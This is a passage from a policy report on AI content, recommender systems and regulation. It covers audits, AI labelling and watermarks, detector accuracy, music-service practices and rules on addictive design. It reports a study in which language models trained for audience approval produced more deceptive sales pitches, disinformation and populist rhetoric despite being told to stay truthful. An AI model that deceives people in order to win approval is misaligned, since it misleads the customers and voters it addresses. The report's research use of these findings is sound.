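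Article 34 does not name cultural diversity among these risks, which are illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health, minors and well-being. The rights it mentions include media pluralism, so an auditor could reasonably check whether a ranker narrows the range of news outlets that people see. The case for auditing a ranker's effect on regional songs is weaker. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the Union to respect cultural, religious and linguistic diversity, but that is a duty of public institutions, and it is unclear whether a music feed could violate it. This uncertainty also affects researchers, whose claim to internal data depends on studying a systemic risk.

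The law helps with one part of the audit by requiring large platforms to offer a version of their recommendations that does not use profiles of their users, which gives auditors a second ranking for comparison. This version isn't neutral, since it may show everyone the same hits. Solarova and colleagues point out that auditors also have trouble confirming that it uses no profiling.

The published audits have fallen well short of measuring drift. Solarova and colleagues examined four reports from the first round, which appeared in late 2024, and looked at how the auditors had checked the rules on user control over recommendations, advertising to minors and the use of sensitive data in advertising. None of these rules concerns variety, but the way the auditors checked user control shows how little they measured:

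| Platform and auditor | How the auditor checked user control over recommendations |
|---|---|
| YouTube, Ernst & Young | Changed the settings and concluded that they influenced the recommendations, but did not say by how much |
| Facebook and Instagram, Ernst & Young | Confirmed that the settings existed and were easy to reach, in two nearly identical reports |
| TikTok, KPMG | Could not get enough evidence to confirm that the settings worked during the whole period |

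KPMG admitted the gap and reached a negative conclusion about TikTok, while the other platforms passed their audits on evidence that was no stronger. An auditor who tests less, or claims more, can therefore produce a better result for the client. Solarova and colleagues trace part of the problem to methods designed for financial reporting, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow. The same can't be assumed of a recommender that retrains constantly. Later rounds of audits may be more thorough.

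The platform pays the auditor and can hire a different one next time, and better methods would not remove this conflict of interest. Solarova and colleagues mention state-funded auditors and regular rotation of firms as alternatives that have received too little attention. They also recommend more use of test accounts, which outside researchers can run without the platform's money. A platform might learn to recognize these accounts and show them a more varied feed than real users get, but comparing the test accounts' feeds with feeds donated by real users would reveal the difference.

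## Labelling AI content and certifying human work

An auditor can't tell whether a ranker favours AI-written content without knowing which content AI wrote. A reader who wants a novel by a person needs the same information, and so does a streaming service that wants to keep generated tracks out of its recommendations. Labels can supply it by marking AI content or by certifying human work. Their effect depends on whether a person or a machine reads them.

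### Machine preference

Some automated systems choose AI-written content over comparable human work, a tendency known as machine preference. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested for it with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had a human-written description, and five language models each wrote another. The same models then chose between a human and an AI description of the same item, with every pair shown in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first.

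When GPT-4 wrote the AI version, the models chose it for 89% of products, 78% of papers and 70% of films, while people chose it for 36%, 61% and 58%. If the models chose GPT-4's descriptions only because they were better, people should have preferred them about as strongly. But the figures for people come from only 13 research assistants, and the gap disappeared for film summaries written by the older GPT-3.5 (56% for models, 57% for people).

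The models do not seem to favour their own prose in particular. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same data and found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6) after adjusting for how appealing each model's writing was to the others and how much each model preferred AI text in general. A seller could therefore write one description that appeals to all five models, and a shopping site would gain little by replacing one model with another.

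Other kinds of automated judgment show a similar preference. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers favoured AI-written papers, and that human papers scored higher after a model polished their wording. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) summarizes studies in which search systems that match queries by meaning favoured AI-made text, images and videos.

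This preference may come from training. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) tested 13 search models on 14 datasets and traced the preference to training on examples that show which passages answer a query. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found no uniform preference in keyword search. Developers may therefore be able to reduce search models' preference for AI text without labelling anything.

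### Labels for people and labels for rankers

A notice on a screen can change what a person reads or buys, but it doesn't affect an AI shopping assistant that ignores it. A label can act directly on machine preference only if the ranking system reads it and has a rule for using it.

Suppose a literature-search tool chooses between abstracts as the models in Laurito's experiment did, picking the AI version 78% of the time, while people pick it 61% of the time. The natural logarithm of the odds is ln(0.78/0.22), or 1.27, for the tool and ln(0.61/0.39), or 0.45, for people. If the tool ranks by scores on this scale, subtracting the difference of 0.82 from the score of every abstract labelled as AI-written would make its choices match people's.

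The same calculation for product descriptions gives a correction of 2.67, more than three times as large, so a single penalty for all AI content would be wrong almost everywhere. The correction also misses any AI text without a label. (A diversity objective avoids this problem, since it rewards difference whoever made the content, but it doesn't remove the preference itself.)

Another method, which needs no labels, is to rewrite two answers in the same style before a model judges them. Żatuchin cites work by Chen and colleagues in which this cut the model's preference for its own answers by a third to a half. A search engine could use the rewritten texts only for ranking and still show readers the originals.

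### What happens when the stated author changes

A simpler idea is to show an AI judge the label and let it decide what to do. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) tested how much such labels affect judgments. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of two passages better matched a given style.

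| Labels shown | People choosing the AI version | AI judges choosing the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels shifted choices toward the passage labelled as human, by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among AI judges. The AI judges showed the same pattern when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame does not explain it. Without labels, the AI judges did not prefer AI text, so machines' preference for it may be weaker in literary style than in sales pitches.

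The correct label made the AI judges choose AI text about 20 points less often. In Laurito's experiment, the models chose AI abstracts 17 points more often than people did. An AI judge that saw correct labels might therefore be roughly fair on abstracts, but only because two unrelated biases cancelled out. In literary style, the models had no preference for AI text to offset, so the label created a bias against AI text.

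Labels that name a particular model can also bias AI judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), work scored about 4.9 when the label credited it to the judging model and about 4.5 when the label credited another, regardless of who had produced it. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that the effect varies with the judge and the text. When the label named a rival model, Claude scored one text 0.77 points higher, while Gemini scored another text 0.28 points lower. It is therefore safer to hide the label from an AI judge and apply any correction afterwards, by a fixed rule that people can inspect.

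### Four ways to establish origin

All of this assumes that the label is right. There are four main ways to establish who or what made a work.

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that the generator puts into its output. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a method for text in 2023. Before each token, a secret key splits the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" part, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Anyone with the key can count them. If the two parts are the same size, 200 tokens of human text should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 is 5.7 standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance in about one in a hundred million human texts. But the same proportion in a 20-token caption, 14 green tokens, is weak evidence, because about 6% of human captions would have at least that many.

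Paraphrasing the text with another model can erase the watermark, and people who run an open-weight model can turn watermarking off. Some users also worry that watermarks make prose worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts reject this claim and that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text.

A *signed provenance record* travels with a file and lists where it came from and how people or programs edited it. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The camera or program computes a digital fingerprint of the file and signs it together with the record, so a file altered later no longer matches its fingerprint. But screenshots do not carry the record and many websites strip it from uploads, so a file without one could have come from anywhere.

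A valid signature also shows only who vouches for a file. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer showed that the multiple-exposure mode could make the camera sign a picture it had not taken.

A *detector* looks for traces that generators leave in their output. It needs no cooperation from whoever made the work, so it is the most practical choice for a platform that receives many undeclared AI uploads. However, it sometimes mistakes human work for AI output and AI output for human work, and it may miss output from new generators or tracks that people have edited to fool it.

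*Certification* covers human work instead of AI work. Under the Authors Guild's Human Authored scheme, which began in the United States in 2025, writers declare that a person wrote the book and receive a licence to use the Guild's mark. The declaration is easy to make, even falsely. A stricter scheme could inspect drafts, recording sessions or a publisher's editing process, but that costs more and still isn't foolproof, since a language model can produce convincing rough drafts.

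### How often a detector's flag is right

A detector's error rates do not by themselves tell a musician how likely a flag is to be right. Suppose that a detector catches 95% of AI-made uploads and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and that a service receives 100,000 uploads:

| | 30% AI-made | 1% AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made uploads | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 28,500 | 950 |
| Human uploads | 70,000 | 99,000 |
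| False flags | 700 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 97.6% | 49.0% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but when AI uploads are rare, slightly more than half of its flags are wrong. A service that receives mostly bulk uploads can therefore act on flags with some confidence, but a publisher that has worked with the same novelists for years should not.

A second check helps if its mistakes differ from the first detector's. If it had the same error rates but made its errors independently, about 903 correct flags and 10 false ones would remain in the 1% case. Another detector trained on the same songs would probably repeat many of the first one's errors. Human listeners are little help, since almost nobody in Deezer's 2025 survey could tell AI songs from a real one. Asking musicians for their project files is a more independent check, and the service would need to do it only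 for the 1,940 flagged uploads.

### What music services do with labels

Wendel writes that by October 2026 Deezer had used its detector to keep more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations and to tag over 14 million albums. Deezer also announced a setting, due before the end of the year, that will let listeners exclude AI music from their searches. The exclusion from recommendations applies to every listener, while the search setting will affect only those who turn it on.

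According to Simpson's *Daily deliveries keep increasing*, AI tracks grew from 18% of Deezer's daily uploads in early 2025 to 44% in April 2026. So neither tagging nor the exclusion has stopped people from uploading them. This is unsurprising if most of the uploading is royalty fraud, since what matters to fraudsters is whether the service pays. Deezer withholds royalties for the fraudulent streams it detects.

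Fraud is also a much wider problem than AI music. CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026) reports that 8% of all streams on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent. Even by the highest estimates, AI tracks accounted for only about a third of those fraudulent streams.

Other services have adopted parts of this approach. Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI* reports that TIDAL announced in June 2026 that it would tag fully AI-generated music and pay it no royalties, and that Qobuz and Apple Music launched tagging systems earlier in the year. Two record-industry bodies, the RIAA and the IFPI, are campaigning for shared labels: "AI-generated" for fully synthetic tracks and "AI-assisted" for partly synthetic ones. Artists, record companies and distributors would apply these labels voluntarily, so the scheme would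 work least well against fraudulent uploaders.

In the November 2026 survey that Wendel reports, 80% of respondents wanted labels on all AI music, including music that AI only helped to make, and 72% of streaming users wanted to know when a service recommended a fully AI-generated track. Deezer sells its detector to other companies, so it has an interest in publicizing such results.

### What the law requires in December 2026

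Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets out its transparency duties, has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains who has to do what:

- Companies that provide chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.
- Companies that provide generators must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can read.
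- Organizations and professionals who use these systems must visibly label deepfakes, meaning realistic content that could pass as authentic. They must do the same for AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance or an editor controls it and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

The 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left these duties almost unchanged, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The exception was that generators already on the market before August got a grace period for machine-readable marking. It ended on 2 December, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure is the maximum.

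A code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, describes how companies can comply. It is voluntary, though Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) expects it to become an important reference point. Companies that do not sign have to demonstrate compliance another way and may receive more requests for information.

For cultural drift, the gaps in these duties matter as much as the duties. A company whose model writes a novel must put a machine-readable mark in the text, but the publisher generally doesn't have to tell readers, because a novel isn't published to inform the public. It is less clear whether a song by an invented singer requires disclosure, since the Commission's definition of a deepfake includes people who could plausibly exist. For evidently artistic or fictional works, a disclosure must not spoil the audience's enjoyment.

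Article 50 also does not require rankers to read the marks. Text that one machine sends to another needs no mark if no human is exposed to it. This exemption could cover a product pitch that an AI seller writes for an AI buyer, although machine preference would be least constrained there.

China's rules give platforms a larger role. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on several kinds of AI content that could mislead the public, and hidden labels in the files' metadata. Users must declare AI content when they post it. Platforms must check the metadata and add a notice that the post is AI-generated if the evidence is a hidden label, may be AI-generated if it is the user's declaration, or is suspected to be AI-generated if it is other traces. Platforms could use this information to rank posts, but the Measures don't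 require them to rank AI content lower.

### Work that is partly AI

Most of these rules are harder to apply to the many works that combine human and synthetic material. A songwriter may write the words and melody but generate the drums, and a novelist may ask a chatbot to fix the dialogue in one chapter. A label that covers every use of AI, including spelling correction, will soon be on nearly everything, and readers will learn little from it. If the label covers only fully generated work, creators may be able to avoid it by changing a few lines.

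EU law does not require AI generators to mark output when they only assist with standard editing, such as spelling and grammar, or do not substantially alter the user's text or its meaning. This is a difficult place to draw the line, because the models in Sourati and colleagues' rewriting experiment made texts more alike while barely changing their meaning. If regulators focus on meaning, much such rewriting could go unmarked. The papers polished for *LLM-REVal* also kept their content but became more like AI-written papers in most of the language features measured, and AI reviewers gave them higher scores.

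A short statement of what AI did would be more useful than a single label. A listener learns more from "Lyrics and vocals by the artist, drums generated" than from "AI-assisted", and a ranker could treat the human and generated parts differently. But such statements rely on honesty, and the halo effect puts honest creators at a disadvantage. A novelist who admits to using a chatbot for one chapter may lose readers to one who used it for ten and said nothing.

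### False trust and the cost to small creators

When some works have an AI label, people may assume that humans made the rest. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect with news. Putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without a warning.

How misleading that assumption is depends on how much AI work goes unlabelled. Among the 100,000 uploads of which 30% are AI-made, the detector misses 1,500, so about 2% of the unflagged uploads are AI. If the service instead relied on uploaders to declare AI use, and only half of the AI uploads were declared, 15,000 of the 85,000 unlabelled uploads would be AI, or nearly 18%. A missing label would still be evidence of human work, but much weaker evidence than many listeners will assume. A service could reduce the problem by distinguishing "checked, no sign of AI" from "not checked".

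False flags do the most harm to people with little money or influence. If a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate checked 80,000 human tracks a day, roughly what Deezer may receive, it would wrongly flag 800 of them. Deezer's rate may be far lower. A major record label can get such a mistake fixed quickly, but an unknown singer may not notice it. Music Business Worldwide reports that Deezer also plans to delete AI tracks that nobody has streamed for six months. A wrongly flagged song could therefore drop out of recommendations, lose its few listeners and then be deleted. Deezer could guard against this with little effort by warning the artist and allowing an appeal before deletion.

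Certification can also be a burden. If an inspection costs €200 (an invented figure), it takes 1% of the income from a book that earns €20,000 and 40% of the income from one that earns €500. Poets and musicians who work in small languages are more likely to earn the smaller amount. Free declarations with random inspections would spread the cost more fairly, provided that false declarations have serious consequences.

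### Does certification make human culture a niche?

Handmade furniture survived industrialization, but mostly as a luxury. Certifying work as human-made could have the same result, with a minority paying more for certified novels while everyone else reads whatever is cheapest. This would resemble the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which human culture flourishes but becomes marginal.

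Even a niche market gives some artists an income, keeps skills alive, and gives researchers a collection of recent human work to use as a baseline. Haverals and Martin found a preference for human authorship, which suggests that the market could be fairly large, though choosing between two free passages is different from paying extra for a book.

Platforms' default settings probably do more than badges to determine whether human work stays in the mainstream. Deezer excludes AI tracks from its recommendations, and they still draw only a tiny share of its streams, without listeners having to look for a certificate. It is unclear how much of this is due to the exclusion, since most new songs attract few listeners anyway. A fair test would compare Deezer with a similar service that recommends AI tracks like any others.

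Even a perfect certificate shows only who made a work. A songwriter who grew up with AI-generated pop may write a ghazal without AI that still sounds just like that pop, and the song would rightly be certified as human work.

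## Regulating business models that maximize engagement

Deezer loses little by keeping AI tracks out of its recommendations, because few people listen to them. If a service found that AI tracks kept people listening longer, it would have a reason to promote them, even if every track were labeled. To prevent this, a regulator would have to make promoting them less profitable or prohibit it.

### How income selects designs

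An app funded by advertising earns roughly the number of users, times the minutes each spends there, times the ads per minute, times the price of an ad, so any design that adds minutes adds income. A subscription service earns as much from someone who watches for one hour a month as from someone who watches for fifty, as long as neither cancels. This weakens the incentive to hold people's attention but doesn't remove it, since people who rarely use a service have less reason to keep paying for it.

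Companies find profitable designs by showing two versions to random groups of users and keeping the one that performs better. Creators then adapt their content to the design. If a feed ranks videos by how long people watch, video makers have a reason to open with the most gripping moment and cut anything slow.

Isola (2026) argues in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* that addictive design is a property of a whole service rather than any one feature. Endless scrolling and autoplay remove stopping points, notifications bring users back, and a ranker uses their data to pick content likely to hold their attention. Users keep going because they can't tell when the next good video will come, much as people do at a slot machine.

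The company can still choose the version that loses the test, and it knows roughly what it would lose by doing so. This differs from blind selection, even though the test determines the winner and nobody wants the side effects. Better engineering can fix a ranker that counts exposure as popularity, and its owner may gain from the fix. It won't help with a feed that keeps people watching longer than they would like, because the feed is working as designed. A company that gives up such a design alone may also lose business to a rival that keeps it, which is the main argument for a rule that binds both.

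### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition for an audience makes language models less honest. The title refers to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, about competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice something they value.

El and Zou had two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, write sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. For every training item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o mini, playing 20 different people, commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of this simulated audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the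 model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

A stronger model, GPT-4o, checked the results for harmful content. The table shows the outcome of the text-feedback method. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model to the untrained one, so 50% is a tie.

| Task and harm | Qwen win rate | Qwen's harmful outputs, before and after | Llama win rate | Llama's harmful outputs, before and after |
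|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Elections: populism | 53.0% | 26.7%, 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 57.5% | 1.6%, 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

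Harm rose in nine of the ten cases. For example, a trained model wrote a sales pitch that described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone.

The abstract gives more dramatic figures: 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The gains are percentage points above a 50% win rate, not actual sales or votes. Two of the three comparisons mix different runs. The sales gain comes from training Llama only on winning pitches, which made its marketing 5.7% more deceptive. The 14.0% increase comes from training Llama with text feedback. The vote gain is Llama's, but the increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric are Qwen's, and Qwen gained only 2.4 points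 in that run. The social media figures all come from the same run, in which about 49 of Qwen's 1,024 posts contained disinformation after training, compared with about 17 before.

It's also doubtful that the models won because of false claims. Qwen's sales pitches became about 40% more likely to misrepresent the product but won almost no extra customers, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. A control model trained on randomly chosen versions would show how much of the harm comes from training rather than competition.

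El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, education and income instead of by a biography. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by 19.3% and 18.0% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. The increases in populism and misrepresentation therefore deserve more weight than the other two results.

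Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the rate in the simulation. This confirms that the training made pitches more persuasive, but unlike the simulated customers, a real customer who discovers that the case isn't silicone can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may punish invented claims. They also point out that a simulated audience becomes realistic if people let AI assistants do their shopping.

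When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's own service, the system rejected the job because it concerned elections. They found no comparable barrier for sales or social media. Model providers that are willing to turn customers away can thus limit some of this pressure without waiting for a law.

### Changing the ranking on real platforms

Experiments on working platforms have tested feeds that are not tuned purely for engagement. The effects on what people see, how long they stay and what they think are quite different from one another.

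*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) notes that ranking and resharing features strongly shaped which political posts people saw on Facebook and Instagram in experiments around a US presidential election. But chronological feeds, fewer reshared posts and fewer posts from like-minded sources had no measurable effect on polarization, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

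Stray and colleagues then tried alternatives designed to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension altered what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. One group kept the normal ranking, and each of the others got one of five new ones:

- The first moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
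- The second did the same and moved insults and outrage down.
- The third recommended posts that break political stereotypes, such as a liberal group taking a conservative position.
- The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to find valuable.
- The fifth added news from 95 credible sources with different political leanings.

Across all five rankings, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point warmth scale, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points. That is tiny, although the gap has grown by only about 0.6 points a year over recent decades. When the rankings were tested separately, only the second and fifth had a statistically significant effect on polarization. The experiment found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or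 support for political violence.

Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. A less divisive feed doesn't have to reduce the time users spend by much, so a regulator may be asking companies to give up less than they suggest. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankings, which may reduce time spent by more than a few seconds a day in the long run.

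The study has limitations. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, little more than half met the conditions for the analysis, and the last survey had only 3,739 responses. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and it mostly reordered or replaced posts that the platforms had already picked for engagement. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if the platforms themselves changed their ranking, because creators would adapt too. This is plausible, but nobody has yet tested the full remedy.

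A separate controlled experiment in the paper on popularity-based rankings provides causal evidence that rewarding engagement and personalizing the ranking can together increase polarization and the consumption of ideologically extreme content. This evidence supports changing what ranking algorithms reward, but polarization is only one part of culture. Participants in the browser study saw 196 million posts and comments, and analyzing the topics and styles of that content could show whether the new rankings also changed its variety.

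### What each instrument changes for a company

Suppose that a design earns a company 10 more than the alternative (in millions of euros, say). If the company expects a fine of 50 with a probability of 0.1, the expected cost is 0.1 × 50 = 5, and keeping the design still leaves it 5 ahead. A fine deters only if

probability × fine > extra income from the design.

To deter the company, the fine would have to exceed 100 at the same probability, or the probability would have to exceed 0.2 with the same fine. Delay raises the required fine, because if the design earns an extra 10 every year and the case takes three years, the company has gained 30 by the time it pays, and only a fine above 300 would deter it at the same probability. A regulator can order the company to stop, but the order doesn't take back what the company has already earned.

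The table compares six instruments in the same example. All the figures are invented and are based on the assumption that every user brings in the same extra income.

| Instrument | What it does to the company's income | Advantage left to the design |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, with a fine of 50 at a probability of 0.1 | Adds an expected cost of 5 | 5 |
| Off switch that 10% of users turn on | Removes the extra income from those users | 9 |
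| Design off by default, with 20% choosing it | Leaves only the extra income from those users | 2 |
| Free choice of ranker, with 5% switching | Removes the extra income from those users | 9.5 |
| Tax of 10% on advertising income | Takes a tenth of the extra income | 9 |
| Liability, with expected damages of 12 | Costs more than the design earns | −2 |

Only liability makes the alternative more profitable here, but the new default may do more good than one would expect from its number. The company would still offer the design, but 80% of users would no longer get it, whereas an off switch would leave 90% of users with it.

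Bans work best on features that anyone can see. An inspector with a phone can check whether videos play automatically, so the chance of detection is close to 1. But finding out how much weight a ranker gives to watch time requires access to the company's systems. A company can also replace a banned design with its next most profitable one, which might earn 9 more than the harmless alternative.

Letting users choose their own ranker takes the ranking decision away from the company, at least for users who make that choice. The social network Bluesky already lets people subscribe to feeds that other users have built. The browser extension shows that outsiders can rerank a platform's feed on a desktop computer without the platform's cooperation. They can't do this in its phone app, so a law would have to make platforms open their apps to other rankers.

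A flat tax on advertising gives companies little reason to change an app's design, because the design that was most profitable before the tax remains the most profitable after it. Maryland was the first US state to tax digital advertising, at up to 10% for the largest companies. A flat tax could still push companies toward subscriptions, and the revenue could fund better alternatives. A tax that rose steeply with the time each user spends would give companies a direct reason to change the design, but it would also tax apps that people have good reason to use for long periods.

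Liability makes a company pay for the harm its design causes, even if no regulator foresaw that harm. But somebody has to prove the harm. A teenager with an eating disorder can sue, whereas it is hard to see who could sue over the decline of a musical style.

Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, need rules of their own because people keep using them for the relationship, which a ban on endless scrolling wouldn't affect. California's 2025 law requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the companion is not human. These reminders cost the company almost nothing and probably do little to change its incentives. A right to switch off the simulated affection would affect income more, but lonely people who value the affection may be the least likely to use that right.

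### Enforcement in December 2026

The EU has gone furthest in treating engagement itself as the problem. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommender broke the Digital Services Act. It also judged TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*. In July, it reached a similar finding about Facebook and Instagram. Meta could face a fine of up to $12 billion, according to *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026).

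A second finding against TikTok, on 6 November, concerns the ranker more directly. The Commission argues that the "For You" feed leads people from one video about sadness or body image to many more. Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports that the Commission suggests TikTok stop using viewing time to recommend videos and rely more on what users say they want. In Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026), officials say that EU regulators had never before directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major platform, and one describes the case as "addressing a business model".

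TikTok had already tried recommending more varied content, a remedy much like a diversity objective. The Commission found that this did not greatly reduce how often similar videos appeared, according to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*. It also found that clicking "not interested" might not change the feed, because the ranker gives more weight to how long people watch. Adding variety to a ranker has limited effect if the platform still makes money from the ranker holding people's attention.

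TikTok rejects the findings and calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes*. None of these findings is final. The investigation of TikTok began in February 2024 and had not led to a fine by early November, but it did produce binding commitments on advertising transparency in December 2025.

The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*), which would make its maximum fine about $11 billion. Even a 10% chance of that fine is an expected cost of more than $1 billion. But the first fine under the Act, which X received in December 2025, was only £104 million. The ruling came more than a year after the preliminary findings (Jacobs,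 *Europe is coming after infinite scroll*). The Act's deterrent effect therefore depends on how companies expect the Commission to enforce it, not on the maximum fine.

Two EU proposals would add specific rules. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, deals with minors and covers AI companions and general chatbots as well as social media. The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's 2005 rules on unfair commercial practices and cover adults too. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that these proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

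Under the second proposal, people could switch off autoplay, endless content, rewards for daily use, notifications unrelated to their own activity, and features that simulate a personal relationship. The right would apply if a company intended its service to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or could reasonably have foreseen that it would. The proposal doesn't define "compulsive" or "excessive", but National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* points out that a company's own data may be enough to decide whether the right applies. A company that tested a feature and refined it to increase time spent will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the effect.

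Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome a less visible change in the proposal, which treats a decision to continue using a service as a transactional decision, like a purchase. A company that manipulates people into staying could then break consumer law even if those people pay nothing.

The weak point is that adults would get an off switch instead of a safer default. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticizes the Commission for leaving too much to users. The Social Democrats in the European Parliament want addictive features to stay off until a user agrees to them, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. In the invented example, that change would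 lower the design's advantage from 9 to 2. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken a position.

In the United States, most constraints on these business models come from courts and state legislatures. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harm that the design of their apps had caused a young woman, and awarded her $6 million. That sum is negligible for either company, but 2,000 such awards would equal the largest possible EU fine for Meta. In September TikTok avoided a trial in Alabama by agreeing to pay at least $100 million and to introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers. New York and California have passed laws that restrict algorithmic feeds for minors unless a parent consents.

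China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The December 2025 draft barred providers from making users' dependence a design goal and required them to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. The ban would influence a company's business decisions more than the reminder requirement, if regulators can prove that the company intended to make users dependent.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. It said it would label the ads and that they would not influence answers. Even if it keeps both promises, longer conversations leave room for more ads, so a rule that only requires labels would not remove the incentive to prolong conversations.

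### Objections

Free speech is the hardest problem for American regulators. In 2024 the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to include in a feed as expression, though it left open whether this covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Rules on autoplay or watch time are easier to defend than rules on content, because they apply equally to a sermon and a cooking video. A law requiring platforms to rank posts with cross-party appeal higher, as one ranking in the browser study did, would be much harder to justify, because the government would be favouring some political speech over the rest.

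Companies also argue that they give people what they want, and the evidence partly supports this. Participants in the browser study did not enjoy the new rankings more, and many users would be annoyed if their music stopped after every song. But a ranker that gives watch time more weight than a click on "not interested" is relying on a doubtful measure of what people want. Regulators can meet this objection better with defaults that people can change than with bans, because anyone who likes endless scrolling can turn it back on.

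Some companies will look for ways around the rules. A platform could put the off switch deep in its settings or replace autoplay with a large button that is hard to resist. Article 29 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would forbid any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with its rules on digital practices. The Commission could also add to the list of banned manipulative designs without a new law. Both measures would make evasion riskier, but regulators would still have to notice it, and up to three sets of authorities could supervise closely related conduct by one social network.

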